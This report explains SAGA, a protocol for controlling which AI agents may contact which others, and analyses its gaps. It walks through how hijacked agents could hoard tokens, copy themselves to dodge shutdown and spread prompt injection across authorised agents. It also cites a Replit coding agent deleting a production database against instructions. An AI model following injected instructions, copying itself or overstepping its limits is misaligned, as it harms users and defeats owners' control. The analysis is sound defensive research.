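# SAGA: a security architecture for governing multi-agent AI systems

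## What SAGA is for and what it trusts

SAGA (Security Architecture for Governing Agentic systems) is a design, with working code, for controlling which AI agents may contact which others, for how long and how often. An agent here is software that uses a large language model to plan and carry out tasks for one person, and it may contact other people's agents as it works. Georgios Syros, Anshuman Suri, Jacob Ginesin, Cristina Nita-Rotaru and Alina Oprea developed SAGA at Northeastern University. Their paper first appeared in April 2025, a revision with formal proofs followed in August, and they presented the work at NDSS, a leading computer security conference, in February 2026.

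Syros, Suri and colleagues' *SAGA* (2025) uses the example of scheduling a meeting. Alice's calendar agent contacts Bob's, the two agents find a time that suits both people, and her agent emails each of them a confirmation. Neither Alice nor Bob has to do anything. But a program Bob knows nothing about has asked to see his calendar. Anyone can write a program and claim it is Alice's, so Bob needs to know whose agent it really is. He also has to decide in advance whether to admit it, because his own agent acts without him. And he needs a way to stop it if it starts asking for too much, perhaps because someone has taken it over.

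### Earlier proposals

Much of this list goes back to OpenAI's 2023 white paper, *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*. It suggested giving each running agent a unique identifier, similar to a business registration, that would record the user responsible for it. The identifier would be optional in many settings, to limit surveillance, but anyone handling private data or money could require it before dealing with an agent. The white paper warned that bad actors would have strong reasons to fake these identifiers. It also argued that users should always be able to shut down their agents and any sub-agents those agents had started.

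Chan, Kolt and colleagues' *IDs for AI Systems* (2024) discusses what such an identifier might contain. Each ID belongs to an instance, roughly one chat session, because two sessions with the same chatbot can behave quite differently if an attacker has tampered with one of them. The ID combines a unique string with attributes, such as a safety certificate or a record of past incidents. Someone could cheat by altering an ID in transit, forging one in a reputable author's name, or attaching a genuine ID to the wrong instance.

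South, Marro and colleagues (2025) added permissions in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*. Alice would issue her agent a signed credential built on OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, the standards behind most "log in with" buttons. A third party could use it to check that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for Alice, and that she has allowed the action. When two agents meet, each would check the other. Otherwise, in one of the paper's examples, an impostor could pose as a hospital's agent and file false claims with an insurer's agent.

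Syros and colleagues complained that nobody had built and tested the designs in this literature, and that the designs did not put users in charge of managing their agents. The first complaint is a matter of record. The second needs explaining, since South and colleagues do let Alice restrict what her own agent may do. Their scheme gives Bob much less control over what other people's agents may do to his. SAGA puts the main control on the receiving side. Bob writes the rules for incoming contact, and a central service applies them before Alice's agent can get a pass.

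Google's Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) has changed since the first SAGA paper criticised it. A2A is a common format that agents from different makers use to describe themselves, on a public "agent card", and to hand each other tasks. Google launched it in April 2025 and later gave it to the Linux Foundation. By August 2026, over 150 organisations backed it and it was running in production in finance, supply chains and mobile platforms, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026). The first SAGA paper objected that A2A had no central registry, no way to set or enforce rules about which agent may contact which, and no defence against hostile agents.

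Part of that is now out of date. Version 1.0, released in March 2026, introduced signed agent cards, which let a reader confirm which domain a card came from. AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) goes through the specification in detail. A2A requires an authorisation check on every operation, and an agent can pause in the middle of a task to ask for permission. But whoever builds the agent decides what to check. The specification leaves the boundaries to "each agent's authorization model", and its current draft leaves undefined what a permission covers, how long it lasts and how anyone revokes it. AGNTCY makes identity software to fill this gap, so it has an interest in pointing it out, but the quotations support its claim. As of late 2026, Bob's A2A agent must check its callers, but A2A gives Bob no standard way to limit Alice's calendar agent to fifteen passes.

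SAGA supplies such a rule and can work on top of A2A. In the August 2025 revision, an A2A message travels inside a SAGA message. SAGA's software checks the sender's pass first and discards the message if the check fails, so an unauthorised request never reaches the A2A software (Nita-Rotaru, *Securing Agentic AI Systems*, 2025).

Other standards work has not made the approach redundant. A July draft at the IETF (2026), the body that sets many internet standards, describes how to apply OAuth and related standards to agents but does not define a new protocol. *AI Identity* (2026), a review from April, found that when one agent delegates to a second and the second to a third, no production-ready standard lets everyone along the chain trace the authority back to the human who started it. SAGA does not fill this gap either, because a SAGA pass covers only one pair of agents. The third agent can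 tell who owns the second, but the pass contains no information about the first.

### The cryptography it uses

SAGA uses standard building blocks. One is the key pair, which consists of a private key that the owner keeps secret and a matching public key that the owner shares freely. Both keys are numbers, and working out the private one from the public one should be infeasible.

Alice can use her private key to produce a digital signature on a message, and anyone who has her public key can check the signature. The check fails if even a single letter of the message is changed. SAGA requires that an attacker be unable to forge Alice's signature on a new message, even after persuading her to sign other messages of his choosing.

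A valid signature shows that the signer holds a certain private key, but not that the signer is Alice. To show that, she needs a certificate, which is a statement linking her name to her public key, signed by an organisation that both sides already trust (a certificate authority). TLS, the protocol behind "https" web addresses, uses certificates to set up an encrypted connection that outsiders cannot read, or alter without detection. On the web, usually only the site presents a certificate, whereas SAGA requires one from both agents.

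The remaining piece is Diffie-Hellman key exchange, by which two parties arrive at the same secret number without ever sending it. They first agree publicly on a prime number p and a base g. Real systems use enormous numbers, but p = 23 and g = 5 will do to show the method:

- Alice picks a secret, 6, and sends Bob 5⁶ mod 23, that is, the remainder when 23 divides 15,625. The remainder is 8.
- Bob picks a secret, 15, and sends Alice 5¹⁵ mod 23, which is 19.
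- Alice raises Bob's number to her own secret: 19⁶ mod 23 = 2.
- Bob does the same with hers: 8¹⁵ mod 23 = 2.

Both now hold the number 2, because both have in effect computed 5 to the power 6 × 15, modulo 23. An eavesdropper has seen 23, 5, 8 and 19, but not the secrets 6 and 15. She could try every exponent in a minute with numbers this small, but SAGA assumes that she cannot find the shared number when the numbers are large. Cryptographers call this the computational Diffie-Hellman assumption. SAGA's code runs the same kind of exchange on an elliptic curve, Curve25519, where the shared secret is 256 bits long.

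Diffie-Hellman lets Bob prepare his public numbers ahead of time and leave them with someone else, which is useful for agents that are not always in touch. SAGA calls these numbers one-time keys, and much of its access control works by rationing them.

### Users, agents and the Provider

A user in SAGA is a human with a verified identity who owns one or more agents, registers them and sets their rules. An agent's name begins with its owner's email address, as in alice@company.com:calendar_agent. The Provider is the central service that keeps the registries of users and agents. It decides whether one agent may start contact with another by checking the receiving agent's contact policy, which lists the agents that may get in touch and how many one-time keys each may have. A one-time key lets Alice's agent obtain one access control token from Bob's. This token, the pass mentioned above, has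 an expiry time and a maximum number of requests.

Nita-Rotaru compares the arrangement with three older systems. Kerberos uses tokens to control access to services on a network, and the messaging app Signal helps people find each other and set up an encrypted conversation. She describes the third, Matrix, as an open-source, federated version of Signal, in which many independently run servers share the work. SAGA has one Provider, so it is closer to Signal in that respect.

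SAGA's first design goal is for users to control their agents' entire lifecycle. Alice installs and registers her agent, and only she can end its participation. She can do so at any time by uninstalling it or by deactivating it at the Provider so that other agents no longer find it. If her agent misbehaves, Bob can block it from obtaining new keys for his own agent, but he cannot remove it from the system. This restriction prevents users from disabling each other's agents, but it also leaves a harmful agent available to everyone who has not blocked it, unless its owner acts.

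Limited trust is another stated goal, though it is slightly at odds with having a central service on which everyone depends. As a compromise, the Provider does not handle what the agents exchange. Once Alice's agent has its token, the two agents talk directly over TLS, although the Provider still learns who asked to contact whom.

The design also assumes that attackers will compromise some agents, and it aims to keep the window of vulnerability short. A stolen token works only until it expires or reaches its request limit. SAGA also aims to support many agents and add little delay, but shorter-lived tokens make this harder because they require more trips to the Provider. Users choose how to balance security against this overhead. The last goal is for agents to complete their tasks as well as they would without SAGA, whatever language model they run on.

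### What it takes for granted

All of this depends on assumptions, which the April 2025 paper sets out fairly openly. Each removes some kind of attack from consideration.

- The Provider follows the protocol. It may be "honest-but-curious", meaning that it may study the records and traffic patterns it sees, but it does not hand out keys against Bob's policy, and nobody tampers with its registries. This rules out a corrupt operator or a successful break-in. It is the heaviest assumption of the lot, and two of SAGA's own authors later attacked it in Laws, Oprea and Nita-Rotaru's *Attacks and Mitigations for Distributed Governance of Agentic AI under Byzantine Adversaries* (2026).
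- An outside identity service confirms at sign-up that each user is human. This rules out agents that open accounts and register further agents on their own. The Provider relies on the service's word, so the barrier is only as good as the service's checks.
- Attackers do not have other users' login details. They can register agents under their own names but cannot pose as Alice. Stolen passwords therefore fall outside the analysis, although someone who could log in as Alice could rewrite her agents' contact policies or switch the agents off.
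- The cryptography is sound and secret keys stay secret. This rules out forged signatures and broken encryption, and with TLS it also covers eavesdropping, tampering and replayed messages on the network. It cannot hold for every key, since the same paper goes on to consider hijacked agents whose keys the attacker can use. The sensible reading is that it protects the keys of parties that nobody has compromised.
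- Every agent has a public IP address at which others can reach it directly. This rules out agents behind a router that shares one address among several devices. The paper says that it has personal devices in mind, and a great many phones and home computers sit behind just such a router, so a real deployment would need some kind of relay.
- The network protects against flooding. An attacker who simply buries the Provider or an agent in traffic is somebody else's problem.

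The slides for the conference talk, *SAGA* by Syros, Suri and colleagues (2026), also say that users "trust each other". Taken literally, this would make contact policies largely unnecessary. At the same point in her 2025 talk, Nita-Rotaru says instead that users know each other's public keys, a much weaker condition and probably the intended one.

### What it does not try to do

SAGA does not aim to defend against prompt injection, which the conference slides list under "Non-Goals". Prompt injection is the placing of text in an agent's input that makes the agent follow an attacker's instructions. Suppose Alice's calendar agent reads a web page with hidden text telling it to get Bob's appointments for the next month. The agent still has Alice's name, her certificates and a valid token, so SAGA will let it through and can only limit how many requests it makes and for how long. SAGA also does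 not inspect messages between agents for such instructions. The 2025 paper recommends using SAGA alongside separate defences against prompt injection.

A second non-goal, according to Nita-Rotaru, is controlling what an agent's code does. SAGA governs contact between agents, but not what an agent does on its owner's machine with its owner's files and tools.

These exclusions are large. SAGA would not have prevented either of two cases that Laws and colleagues cite to show why agents need governing. EchoLeak, a prompt injection flaw discovered in June 2025, let a malicious email extract private data from Microsoft's Copilot without the user doing anything. The following month, a coding agent from the company Replit misused access it already had and deleted a customer's entire production database against explicit instructions.

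## Registering an agent and letting another agent reach it

Before Alice's calendar agent can ask Bob's for a free hour, Alice and Bob each need an account with the Provider, and both agents need an entry in its registry. Syros and colleagues describe the full procedure in their April 2025 paper, and later descriptions follow the same outline.

### Registering the user

Alice signs up with a passphrase and her email address, which becomes her identifier. Her software generates a signing key pair, and an outside certificate authority issues a certificate for the public key. She checks the Provider's certificate, opens a TLS connection and sends her details. The Provider then asks an external identity service to confirm who she is. If the service does, and her email address has no account yet, the Provider stores her certificate and a hash of her passphrase (a scrambled form that is hard to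 reverse).

The certificate lets other agents rely on Alice's signature when she later signs her agents' details. The human check prevents an agent from opening its own account, which would leave nobody accountable for it. In the walkthrough that Syros and colleagues published with their code, sign-up requires only an email address and a password, so anyone deploying the code should make sure that users also go through a real identity check.

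### Registering the agent

Alice gives the agent its identifier, alice@company.com:calendar_agent, and adds the name of the device it runs on, its IP address and its port. Her software then generates several keys for it:

- A TLS key pair, with a certificate. The agent uses this to prove its identity whenever it connects to another agent. Without it, an impostor could connect under the agent's name.
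- A long-term access control key pair, which the agent uses when it asks others for access. Without it, Bob's agent could not make a token that only Alice's agent can use.
- A batch of one-time key pairs, for when other agents ask it for access. Without these the Provider would have nothing to ration, and any registered agent that knew the address could ask for a token as often as it liked.

Alice signs a statement that covers the agent's identifier, its address, its two long-term public keys and the Provider's public key. The Provider's key shows which Provider the agent belongs to. She also separately signs each one-time public key along with the agent's identifier. These signatures protect anyone who looks up her agent. If someone changed the registry entry to point to a different machine, or added their own one-time key, the signature would no longer match.

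This protection depends on the certificate authority. In the design, the authority is an outside organisation, but Syros and colleagues ran it as part of the Provider in their test system. Anyone who controlled both could issue a false certificate in Alice's name and sign a false entry to match, so a real deployment would need to keep them separate.

Alice now logs in and uploads the public keys, the signatures and a contact policy, while the agent keeps the private keys. The Provider checks the certificate and signatures and confirms that no other agent has the same identifier or address. If two agents could share an identifier, a rule admitting one would also admit the other. The Provider then signs the whole record and returns the signature to Alice. Her agent will show this signature to Bob's agent to prove that it is registered, so Bob's agent doesn't have to ask the Provider about every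 caller.

### The contact policy

Bob writes a contact policy for his calendar agent when he registers it. Each rule consists of a pattern and a budget, which is the number of one-time keys that the Provider may give to any one agent matching the pattern. An asterisk stands for any text. Suppose Bob uses the sample policy from the April 2025 paper:

| Pattern | Budget | Matches Alice's calendar agent? |
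|---|---|---|
| `alice@company.com:calendar_agent` | 15 | Yes |
| `*@company.com:calendar_agent` | 10 | Yes |
| `*@company.com:*` | 25 | Yes |
| `bob@mail.com:*` | 100 | No |

Alice's calendar agent matches three of the rules, but the Provider applies only the most specific one, so the agent gets 15 keys rather than 25 or the total of 50. A colleague's calendar agent gets 10, and their email agent gets 25. An agent from outside the company matches no rule unless it belongs to Bob himself, and the Provider returns −1. It returns −1 rather than 0 so that Bob can distinguish between an agent his policy does not admit and one that has used up its budget.

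The patterns that match Alice's agent here run from narrow to broad, so the most specific rule is clear. Other policies can be ambiguous. The pattern `alice@company.com:*` matches any of Alice's agents, and `*@company.com:calendar_agent` matches the calendar agent of anyone at company.com. If Bob's policy contained these two rules and no exact one, Alice's calendar agent would match both, and the April 2025 paper does not define which takes precedence.

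Wildcards can also allow more contact than they appear to. The Provider keeps a separate counter for each pair of agents, so a budget of 25 means 25 keys for every agent that matches. If 200 people at Alice's company each have an email agent, `*@company.com:*` allows those agents 5,000 keys in total, as long as enough keys are available. Owners also choose their agents' names, so anyone at the company can name an agent calendar_agent even if it doesn't handle calendars. One person can also register several agents under different names, each with a fresh budget, because the human check limits who can open an account but not how many agents the account can hold.

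The broadest pattern is a single asterisk. In the walkthrough for the public code, Bob registers an agent with the rule `*`, a budget of 10, and ten one-time keys. Any registered agent may then contact Bob's agent, and the first to do so could take all ten keys. After that, no other agent could get a token until Bob uploaded more keys. These settings may be harmless in a demonstration, but they would be a poor choice for real use.

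The policy covers only incoming contact, so Alice cannot use it to stop her own agent from approaching strangers. *MAGIQ* (Avizeh, Mallick and colleagues, 2026), a later design that two of SAGA's authors worked on, lets users restrict contact in both directions and limit how many messages their agent sends in a session and how long it spends on a task. Avizeh and colleagues also object that SAGA's formal proofs cover the basic security of the messages but not how policies are defined and enforced. For example, a proof that nobody can read a message does not show that the Provider will always pick the right rule.

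### Making contact

Alice's agent has no token for Bob's yet, so it has to go through the Provider.

1. It connects to the Provider over TLS and asks for Bob's agent by its identifier. The Provider finds the rule that applies and checks that some of the budget is left. If the policy does not admit the caller, the Provider does not give out even the address of Bob's agent.
2. The Provider sends Bob's certificate, his agent's address and public keys, and one signed one-time key. It then takes one off the counter. It could save trips by handing over several keys at once, but anyone who hijacked Alice's agent could then use them all.
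3. Alice's agent checks Bob's certificate, and uses the public key in it to check his signatures on the details and the one-time key. Without this step, a doctored entry could send it to an impostor.
4. The two agents connect directly over TLS and check each other's certificates, so that each knows which agent is at the other end.
5. Alice's agent presents the one-time key along with the Provider's signature on its own registration record. Bob's agent checks both. The signature covers the certificate and the access control key of Alice's agent together, which prevents a caller from combining its own certificate with another agent's key.

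Both agents can now work out a shared secret by Diffie-Hellman:

DH(Bob's one-time private key, Alice's public access control key) = DH(Alice's private access control key, Bob's one-time public key)

With the small numbers from the earlier example, suppose Alice's agent has the private access control key 6 and the public key 8, and Bob's one-time key pair is 15 (private) and 19 (public). Both sides compute the shared secret 2. If Alice's agent later receives the one-time public key 21, made from the private key 13, both sides compute 18. The one-time key thus gives each token a fresh secret, while the access control key ties that secret to Alice's agent. Another agent with the one-time public key could not compute the secret, because it would not have her agent's private key.

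A standard function turns the shared secret into an encryption key, and Bob's agent uses this to encrypt the token. The token contains:

- a nonce, which is a random number that makes each token different
- the time of issue
- the expiry time
- Qmax, the maximum number of requests
- the public access control key of Alice's agent

Bob's agent keeps a copy of the token and sends it to Alice's agent, which attaches it to every request. Each time, Bob's agent checks that the token belongs to the sender, has not expired and has not reached Qmax. If another user, Mallory, obtains a copy of the token, her agent still has to connect under its own identity. That identity does not match the access control key inside the token, so Bob's agent closes the connection. To use the token, Mallory would also have to steal the private keys of Alice's agent, and then Bob's agent could not tell the two agents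 apart.

Bob's agent checks these later requests without the Provider, because it already has everything it needs to do so. If the connection drops, the agents open a new one and continue with the same token. Alice's agent returns to the Provider only when its token runs out. Requiring a new one-time key for every interaction would have forced users to generate and store a great many keys. With Qmax set to 10, as in the April 2025 tests of whole tasks, her agent's 15 keys would allow 150 requests before Bob had to renew its budget.

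Ordinary code can do all of this checking without a language model. In the public implementation, a developer places a language-model agent inside a SAGA agent, then calls one function to wait for contact or another to initiate it. The function that runs the model takes the text of the query but does not require a token. A cleverly worded message may mislead the model, but it cannot make the code accept an expired token.

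### Keeping an agent reachable and blocking others

Alice's agent can fail to get a key because it has used up its own budget, or because Bob's agent has no one-time keys left for anyone. Bob can fix the first problem by resetting the counter and the second by uploading new keys. If an owner does neither, eventually nobody can reach his agent, as Laws and colleagues point out. Bob can't easily leave the uploading to his agent, because each new one-time key needs his signature. He could give the agent access to his signing key, but then anyone who hijacked the agent might be able to use the key too.

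Syros and colleagues also recommend replacing the TLS and access control keys from time to time. Someone who secretly copied an agent's access control key could work out the secret behind any one-time key issued to that agent, and replacing the key limits the damage. They leave the procedure to general good practice, but it would have to include new signatures from the owner and the Provider, because the existing ones cover the old keys. Tokens issued to the old access control key would presumably stop working.

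Bob can change his contact policy at any time, but an agent whose rule he deletes may still match a broader one. If he deletes the rule for Alice's calendar agent from the sample policy, the agent still matches the rule for calendar agents at her company and is entitled to 10 keys. If he deletes that rule too, the agent falls under the general company rule and its budget rises to 25 keys.

To block one of Alice's agents, Bob has to give its exact identifier a budget of −1. Her email agent can still contact his agent, because the general company rule covers it. Adding `alice@company.com:*` with a budget of −1 blocks the email agent and any others she registers under new names. Bob can also deactivate his own agent at the Provider, which stops all new contact with it.

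### Tokens already issued

Suppose Bob's agent issues Alice's agent a token valid for 24 hours, and Bob blocks her agent five minutes later. The April 2025 paper is inconsistent about whether the token still works. When Syros and colleagues discuss agents that share their keys, they write that a token stops working if the victim removes its holder from the contact list, or if the holder's agent is no longer active. But when they discuss an attacker who already has a valid token, they claim only that blocking prevents the attacker from getting new one-time keys.

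The protocol itself supports the weaker claim. Blocking changes the policy held by the Provider, but Bob's agent checks the token, and it checks only the recipient, the expiry time and the number of requests. The protocol has no step that notifies Bob's agent of the new policy. So Alice's agent could keep using the token until nine the next morning, or until it reached Qmax.

Later accounts fit this reading. In their 2026 conference slides, Syros and colleagues present reusing tokens without contacting the Provider as an advantage of the design, and Laws and colleagues describe both changing policies and revoking agents as updates to the Provider's registry. The user menu in the public code's walkthrough has no option for blocking an agent, so the walkthrough neither confirms nor rules out this reading.

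Bob could close this gap himself. His agent keeps a copy of every token it issues, so his software could cancel the relevant one whenever he blocked somebody. Alice would have a harder time if she discovered that an attacker had hijacked her agent. She can deactivate it at the Provider, which cuts off its supply of new keys, but Bob's agent and any others that have issued it tokens are not notified. Uninstalling the program does not help if the attacker has already copied its keys and tokens to another machine. The Provider could warn the other agents, since its counters record which ones her agent has obtained keys for, but the protocol includes no such warning.

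Other access systems have a similar problem. According to the OAuth standard for revoking tokens, some servers may learn of a revocation later than others (*Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, 2026). *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) discusses two remedies. One is to check every token with an online service, which adds a network trip each time. The other is to let tokens last only about five minutes and make agents keep renewing them. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) describes revocation as largely unsolved for agents that pass permissions along a chain, and recommends strictly capping the number of operations to limit the harm from a late revocation.

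SAGA's tokens have both an expiry time and a usage cap, so Bob knows how much a blocked agent can still do. But unless his software also cancels existing tokens, blocking an agent only stops it from getting new ones, and he should set the limits with that in mind.

### Carrying A2A messages

Agents that use A2A normally publish their agent cards at a standard web address. According to Laws and colleagues, a SAGA user registering an agent gives the Provider a card containing the agent's identifier and contact information. The Provider passes on the signed contact information only to agents that the contact policy admits. This keeps strangers from looking up how to reach Bob's agent, unless he also publishes the card at the standard address.

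Once Alice's agent has a token, it can send its A2A messages inside SAGA requests. If it sends each message in a separate request, every message counts towards Qmax. A long exchange could therefore use up the token partway through, and Alice's agent would have to use another one-time key to finish.

Syros and colleagues describe each token as "scoped to a specific task", and both agents are supposed to discard it when the task is done, but nothing in the token identifies the task. A2A does not supply this information either because, as AGNTCY points out, an A2A task carries no declared intent. If Bob's agent admits Alice's agent to arrange a meeting, and Alice's agent starts asking about Bob's other appointments instead, the token check will not detect the change.

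## What a malicious or hijacked agent can still do

Once Bob's contact policy admits an agent, SAGA limits how much contact the agent gets but doesn't check whether its intentions are good. In their April 2025 paper, Syros and colleagues list five things an attacker could do with an agent and describe how SAGA responds to each. Some of these responses are stronger than others.

### Five kinds of attack

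Mallory could sign up under her own name, pass the identity check, and register an agent to do harm. Bob's contact policy would still have to allow her agent, but the paper accepts that she might persuade him to add it, and a broad wildcard rule might allow it anyway. Her agent could then contact his like any other caller until Bob notices the abuse and blocks it. He would at least know which account registered the agent, which may deter her.

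An attacker could instead hijack Alice's agent, for example through a website it visits or a tool on her computer. The attacker then has her agent's identity and any tokens it holds, and can contact every agent whose policy admits hers. Syros and colleagues reply that the Provider hands out only one key at a time and that tokens soon run out. Still, Bob knows Alice and has probably given her agent a generous budget, so hijacking it may be more useful to an attacker than registering a new agent.

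The reply also covers only a hijacked agent that contacts others. An attacker who hijacks Bob's agent can do more, because Bob's agent creates the tokens for everyone who contacts it. The attacker can therefore choose the tokens' expiry times and request limits. SAGA also puts no separate limit on what the agent sends back, so Alice's agent might ask it for a free hour and receive the attacker's instructions.

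An agent might also copy itself, either on the same device or onto somebody else's. The copy cannot register because it cannot pass the human check, so it has to use the original's keys and tokens. Both then draw on the same request budget, so copying gains no extra requests. But it makes the agent harder to remove, since Alice might shut down one copy without knowing about the other. The registration record includes the agent's address, so Bob's agent could in principle compare it with the caller's address and detect a call from the wrong machine, but the published protocol does not include this comparison.

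Mallory could do the same thing on purpose by giving her agent's keys and tokens to another attacker. That attacker could do exactly what her agent could do, but would never have gone through an identity check, and Bob would see only Mallory's agent.

The last possibility is a Sybil attack, in which one attacker poses as many different parties. Syros and colleagues say that SAGA prevents this because every agent must be registered with a unique identifier. That does not follow, since one account can hold many agents under different names. Laws and colleagues describe SAGA as allowing each human only one account, but this does not limit the number of agents in that account.

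Bob's protection against someone who registers many agents depends mostly on how he writes his policy. Suppose Mallory works at Alice's company, and Bob's policy admits everyone there and allows each agent 25 keys. If she registered twenty agents, they could collect 500 keys, enough for 5,000 requests at ten per token. If the policy listed only exact names, her agents would get none. Bob can also block all twenty with a single rule for her email address.

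### The eight attack tests

Syros and colleagues built eight attacking agents and ran them against their own system. Seven of the attacks failed:

| Type of attack | What the attacker tried | What stopped it |
|---|---|---|
| No credentials | Connecting without a valid certificate | The receiving agent refused the connection |
| No credentials | Connecting with a certificate but no one-time key or token | The receiving agent ended the session |
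| Bad token | Using a token that had expired or reached its limit | The receiving agent closed the connection |
| Stolen token | Using a token issued to another agent | The token did not match the caller's access control key |
| Impersonation | Presenting the Provider's signature on another agent's record | The signature did not match the caller's details |
| Breach of policy | Asking to contact an agent whose policy did not admit it | The Provider refused to give it a key |
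| Unauthorised registration | Registering copies of itself | Sign-up required a human check |

The eighth attacker had its own valid token, and the receiving agent let it in. The paper describes this as a "short-lived window of vulnerability". In their 2026 conference slides, Syros and colleagues still count all eight attacks as "successfully mitigated", which is accurate only if "mitigated" includes attacks that were limited but not prevented.

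The seven refusals show that the code performs the checks in the design, which is useful to confirm because an implementation can easily omit one. But each test targets a check the designers already knew about, so the tests provide little evidence about flaws they had not thought of. The registration test is the least informative because the researchers had already assumed its result, that an attacker could not get past the human check.

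### How much an admitted agent can do

The paper does not say how many requests the eighth attacker could make, but its rules imply a maximum equal to the number of keys in the attacker's budget times Qmax. With 15 keys and ten requests per key, the maximum is the 150 requests mentioned earlier. This figure is calculated from the rules and was not measured in a test.

A hijacked agent can use up its remaining requests with every agent that admits it. If forty people each allow Alice's agent 150 requests, the attacker can make up to 6,000, minus whatever her agent has already used. If an owner routinely tops up the budget without checking how the agent used it, the attacker can make even more.

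The benefit of handing out one key at a time depends on what the attacker controls. If hidden text on a web page has misled the language model but left the rest of the agent's code intact, the code still waits for one token to run out before it requests another key. If Bob then blocks the agent, it can make at most ten more requests.

An attacker who controls the code, or has copied the agent's keys, need not use up one token before requesting the key for another. The Provider checks only that some of the budget remains. It does not see the traffic between the agents, so it cannot tell whether Alice's agent has used up its most recent token. Under the published protocol, the attacker could apparently collect all 15 keys in a row and exchange them for tokens before sending anything suspicious. Blocking the agent after that would be too late, because the attacker would already have the tokens.

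An agent could hoard 15 tokens in about two and a half seconds at the rate measured in the April 2025 tests, where SAGA added 0.165 seconds per token with the two agents and the Provider on three different continents. Bob's agent could prevent hoarding by refusing to issue a second token while the first was still valid, but the protocol does not require this.

Even ten requests may be too many, because a single reply can reveal private details. In one test, an agent asked another for its owner's expenses on a conference trip, and the first reply gave the hotel, the dates, the meals and the owner's email address. The test intended this, but a malicious agent with a valid token could ask the same question. Bob cannot solve the problem by setting a very low limit, because ordinary work takes several requests. In the published calendar example, the initiating agent sent five messages to arrange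 one half-hour meeting.

SAGA has no abuse detector, so it relies on Bob to notice abuse. The Provider can see who is collecting keys but cannot read the messages. Bob's agent can read them, but the attacker may have fooled it. Alice may not notice either if her hijacked agent keeps booking her meetings as usual.

### What the formal proofs establish

For the August 2025 revision, the researchers modelled SAGA in ProVerif and Verifpal, two programs for analysing security protocols. The user describes a protocol's messages and keys, and the program searches for ways an attacker could break a stated property. In SAGA's models, the attacker controls the network and can intercept any message or create new ones, but cannot break the cryptography.

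Syros and colleagues report proofs that registration is authentic and that communication between agents is authentic and secret. Roughly, an attacker on the network cannot pose as Alice's agent or read the messages it sends to Bob's. These proofs are useful because a protocol can be insecure even when the encryption and signatures it uses are sound.

The "formal security guarantees" that Syros and colleagues claim for the token mechanism in the abstract of their conference paper do not cover the behaviour of an admitted agent. Suppose Mallory's agent uses a valid token to ask for Bob's appointments for the next month, and Bob's agent sends them. Every proven property still holds, because the request really came from Mallory's agent and no outsider read the reply.

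### Prompt injection between admitted agents

Prompt injection is hard for SAGA to stop because the harmful instructions can travel in a properly authorised message. An attack might go like this:

1. Alice's agent reads a web page containing hidden instructions, and its language model follows them.
2. The agent sends Bob's agent a request that contains further instructions.
3. Bob's agent checks the certificate and the token. Both are valid, so it passes the text to its own language model.
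4. The model treats the text as something to act on, and Bob's agent sends similar messages to other agents under its own name.

Encryption protects the harmful text in transit just as it protects an ordinary message, so the Provider cannot screen it.

The agents in Syros and colleagues' tests would have been attractive targets for an attacker. The other agent took the place of each agent's user, so text from outside arrived as if it were a user's request. The agents could also write and run Python code during a task. But each task began with a new agent with no memory of earlier conversations, so an injected instruction would disappear when the task ended unless the agent had saved it somewhere, such as in an email or a calendar entry.

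The April 2025 paper argues that budgets and blocking would prevent a widespread "outbreak". Budgets seem poorly suited to this because they limit how many requests one agent sends another, and an outbreak needs only one successful message per victim. Suppose each hijacked agent can reach ten new agents and hijacks each with a single message. The attack spreads from one agent to 10 more, then 100, then 1,000. After three rounds the attacker controls 1,111 agents, and no agent has used more than one key for any other. The example is deliberately pessimistic, but it shows that a budget of 15 keys provides little protection against this kind of spread.

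The list of who may contact whom is a better barrier to an outbreak. If most users admit only a few named agents, the outbreak soon runs out of new victims, but broad wildcards let it reach many more.

How well blocking works depends on how quickly it happens. The paper says benign agents can easily update their contact policies, but under the protocol their owners have to do it. This is safer, since a hijacked agent could otherwise rewrite its own policy, but it means waiting for a person. In the April 2025 tests, two agents arranged a whole meeting in about 51 seconds, so several rounds of an attack could pass before Bob looked at his phone. He would then have to block agents belonging to people he trusts.

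None of the eight tests involved prompt injection, so the claim about outbreaks has no experimental support.

The SAGA paper sensibly advises combining SAGA with other defences, but it does not test a combination, and some defences may need adapting. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025), which it cites, describes a defence that works out a plan from the user's trusted request and prevents untrusted data from changing it. When Alice's agent contacts Bob's, the request comes from outside, so Bob's agent would need a trusted statement from Bob about what callers may ask for. A SAGA contact policy does not include one.

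### MAGIQ's limits on both agents

MAGIQ, the May 2026 design by Avizeh and colleagues, addresses some of these problems. They criticise SAGA's one-way budgets and the lack of proofs about its policies, and they object that a quantum computer could break its cryptography.

In MAGIQ, both owners set a limit on messages per session, and the lower one applies. If Alice allows 20 messages and Bob allows eight, the limit is eight. The limit holds even if an attacker controls one of the agents, because the other agent enforces it. This helps when the receiving agent is hijacked, a case SAGA largely doesn't address. Each owner can also set a time limit, but if one agent is hijacked, only the other agent's time limit still applies.

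An agent that coordinates several others can also have a total message budget. With a budget of 40 messages for four agents, for example, it could send ten to each. Such a limit would have prevented Alice's hijacked agent from making 6,000 requests to forty people.

MAGIQ counts messages with a hash chain. A hash function scrambles a value in a way that is hard to reverse. Suppose Alice's agent may send three messages. It starts with a secret value s₀ and applies the hash function H three times:

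s₁ = H(s₀), s₂ = H(s₁), s₃ = H(s₂)

Alice's software signs s₃ and the number of messages allowed, and Bob's agent receives the signed values. Alice's agent then includes s₂ in its first message, s₁ in its second and s₀ in its third. Each time, Bob's agent hashes the new value and checks that the result matches the previous one. Bob's agent cannot work out the next value itself, and after s₀ there are none left. The real protocol also includes the session and the other agent's identity in each hash, so a hijacked agent cannot reuse the chain elsewhere.

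Bob's agent also has its own chain, so each agent can check the other's count. But the attacker must not be able to sign a longer chain, so MAGIQ assumes that trusted hardware protects the software that signs on the owner's behalf.

The chains are also meant to show who sent each message. Avizeh and colleagues give the example of a malicious agent that asks an innocent one to write part of a cyberattack. The innocent agent's owner should be able to prove where the request came from. A chain value shows that the malicious agent sent a message, but for messages after the first, it is not obvious how the chain would prove the exact wording to a third party. The agents authenticate the text of those messages with a secret key they share, so either could have produced a valid code for different wording. If an attacker has hijacked Alice's agent, the evidence will point to Alice.

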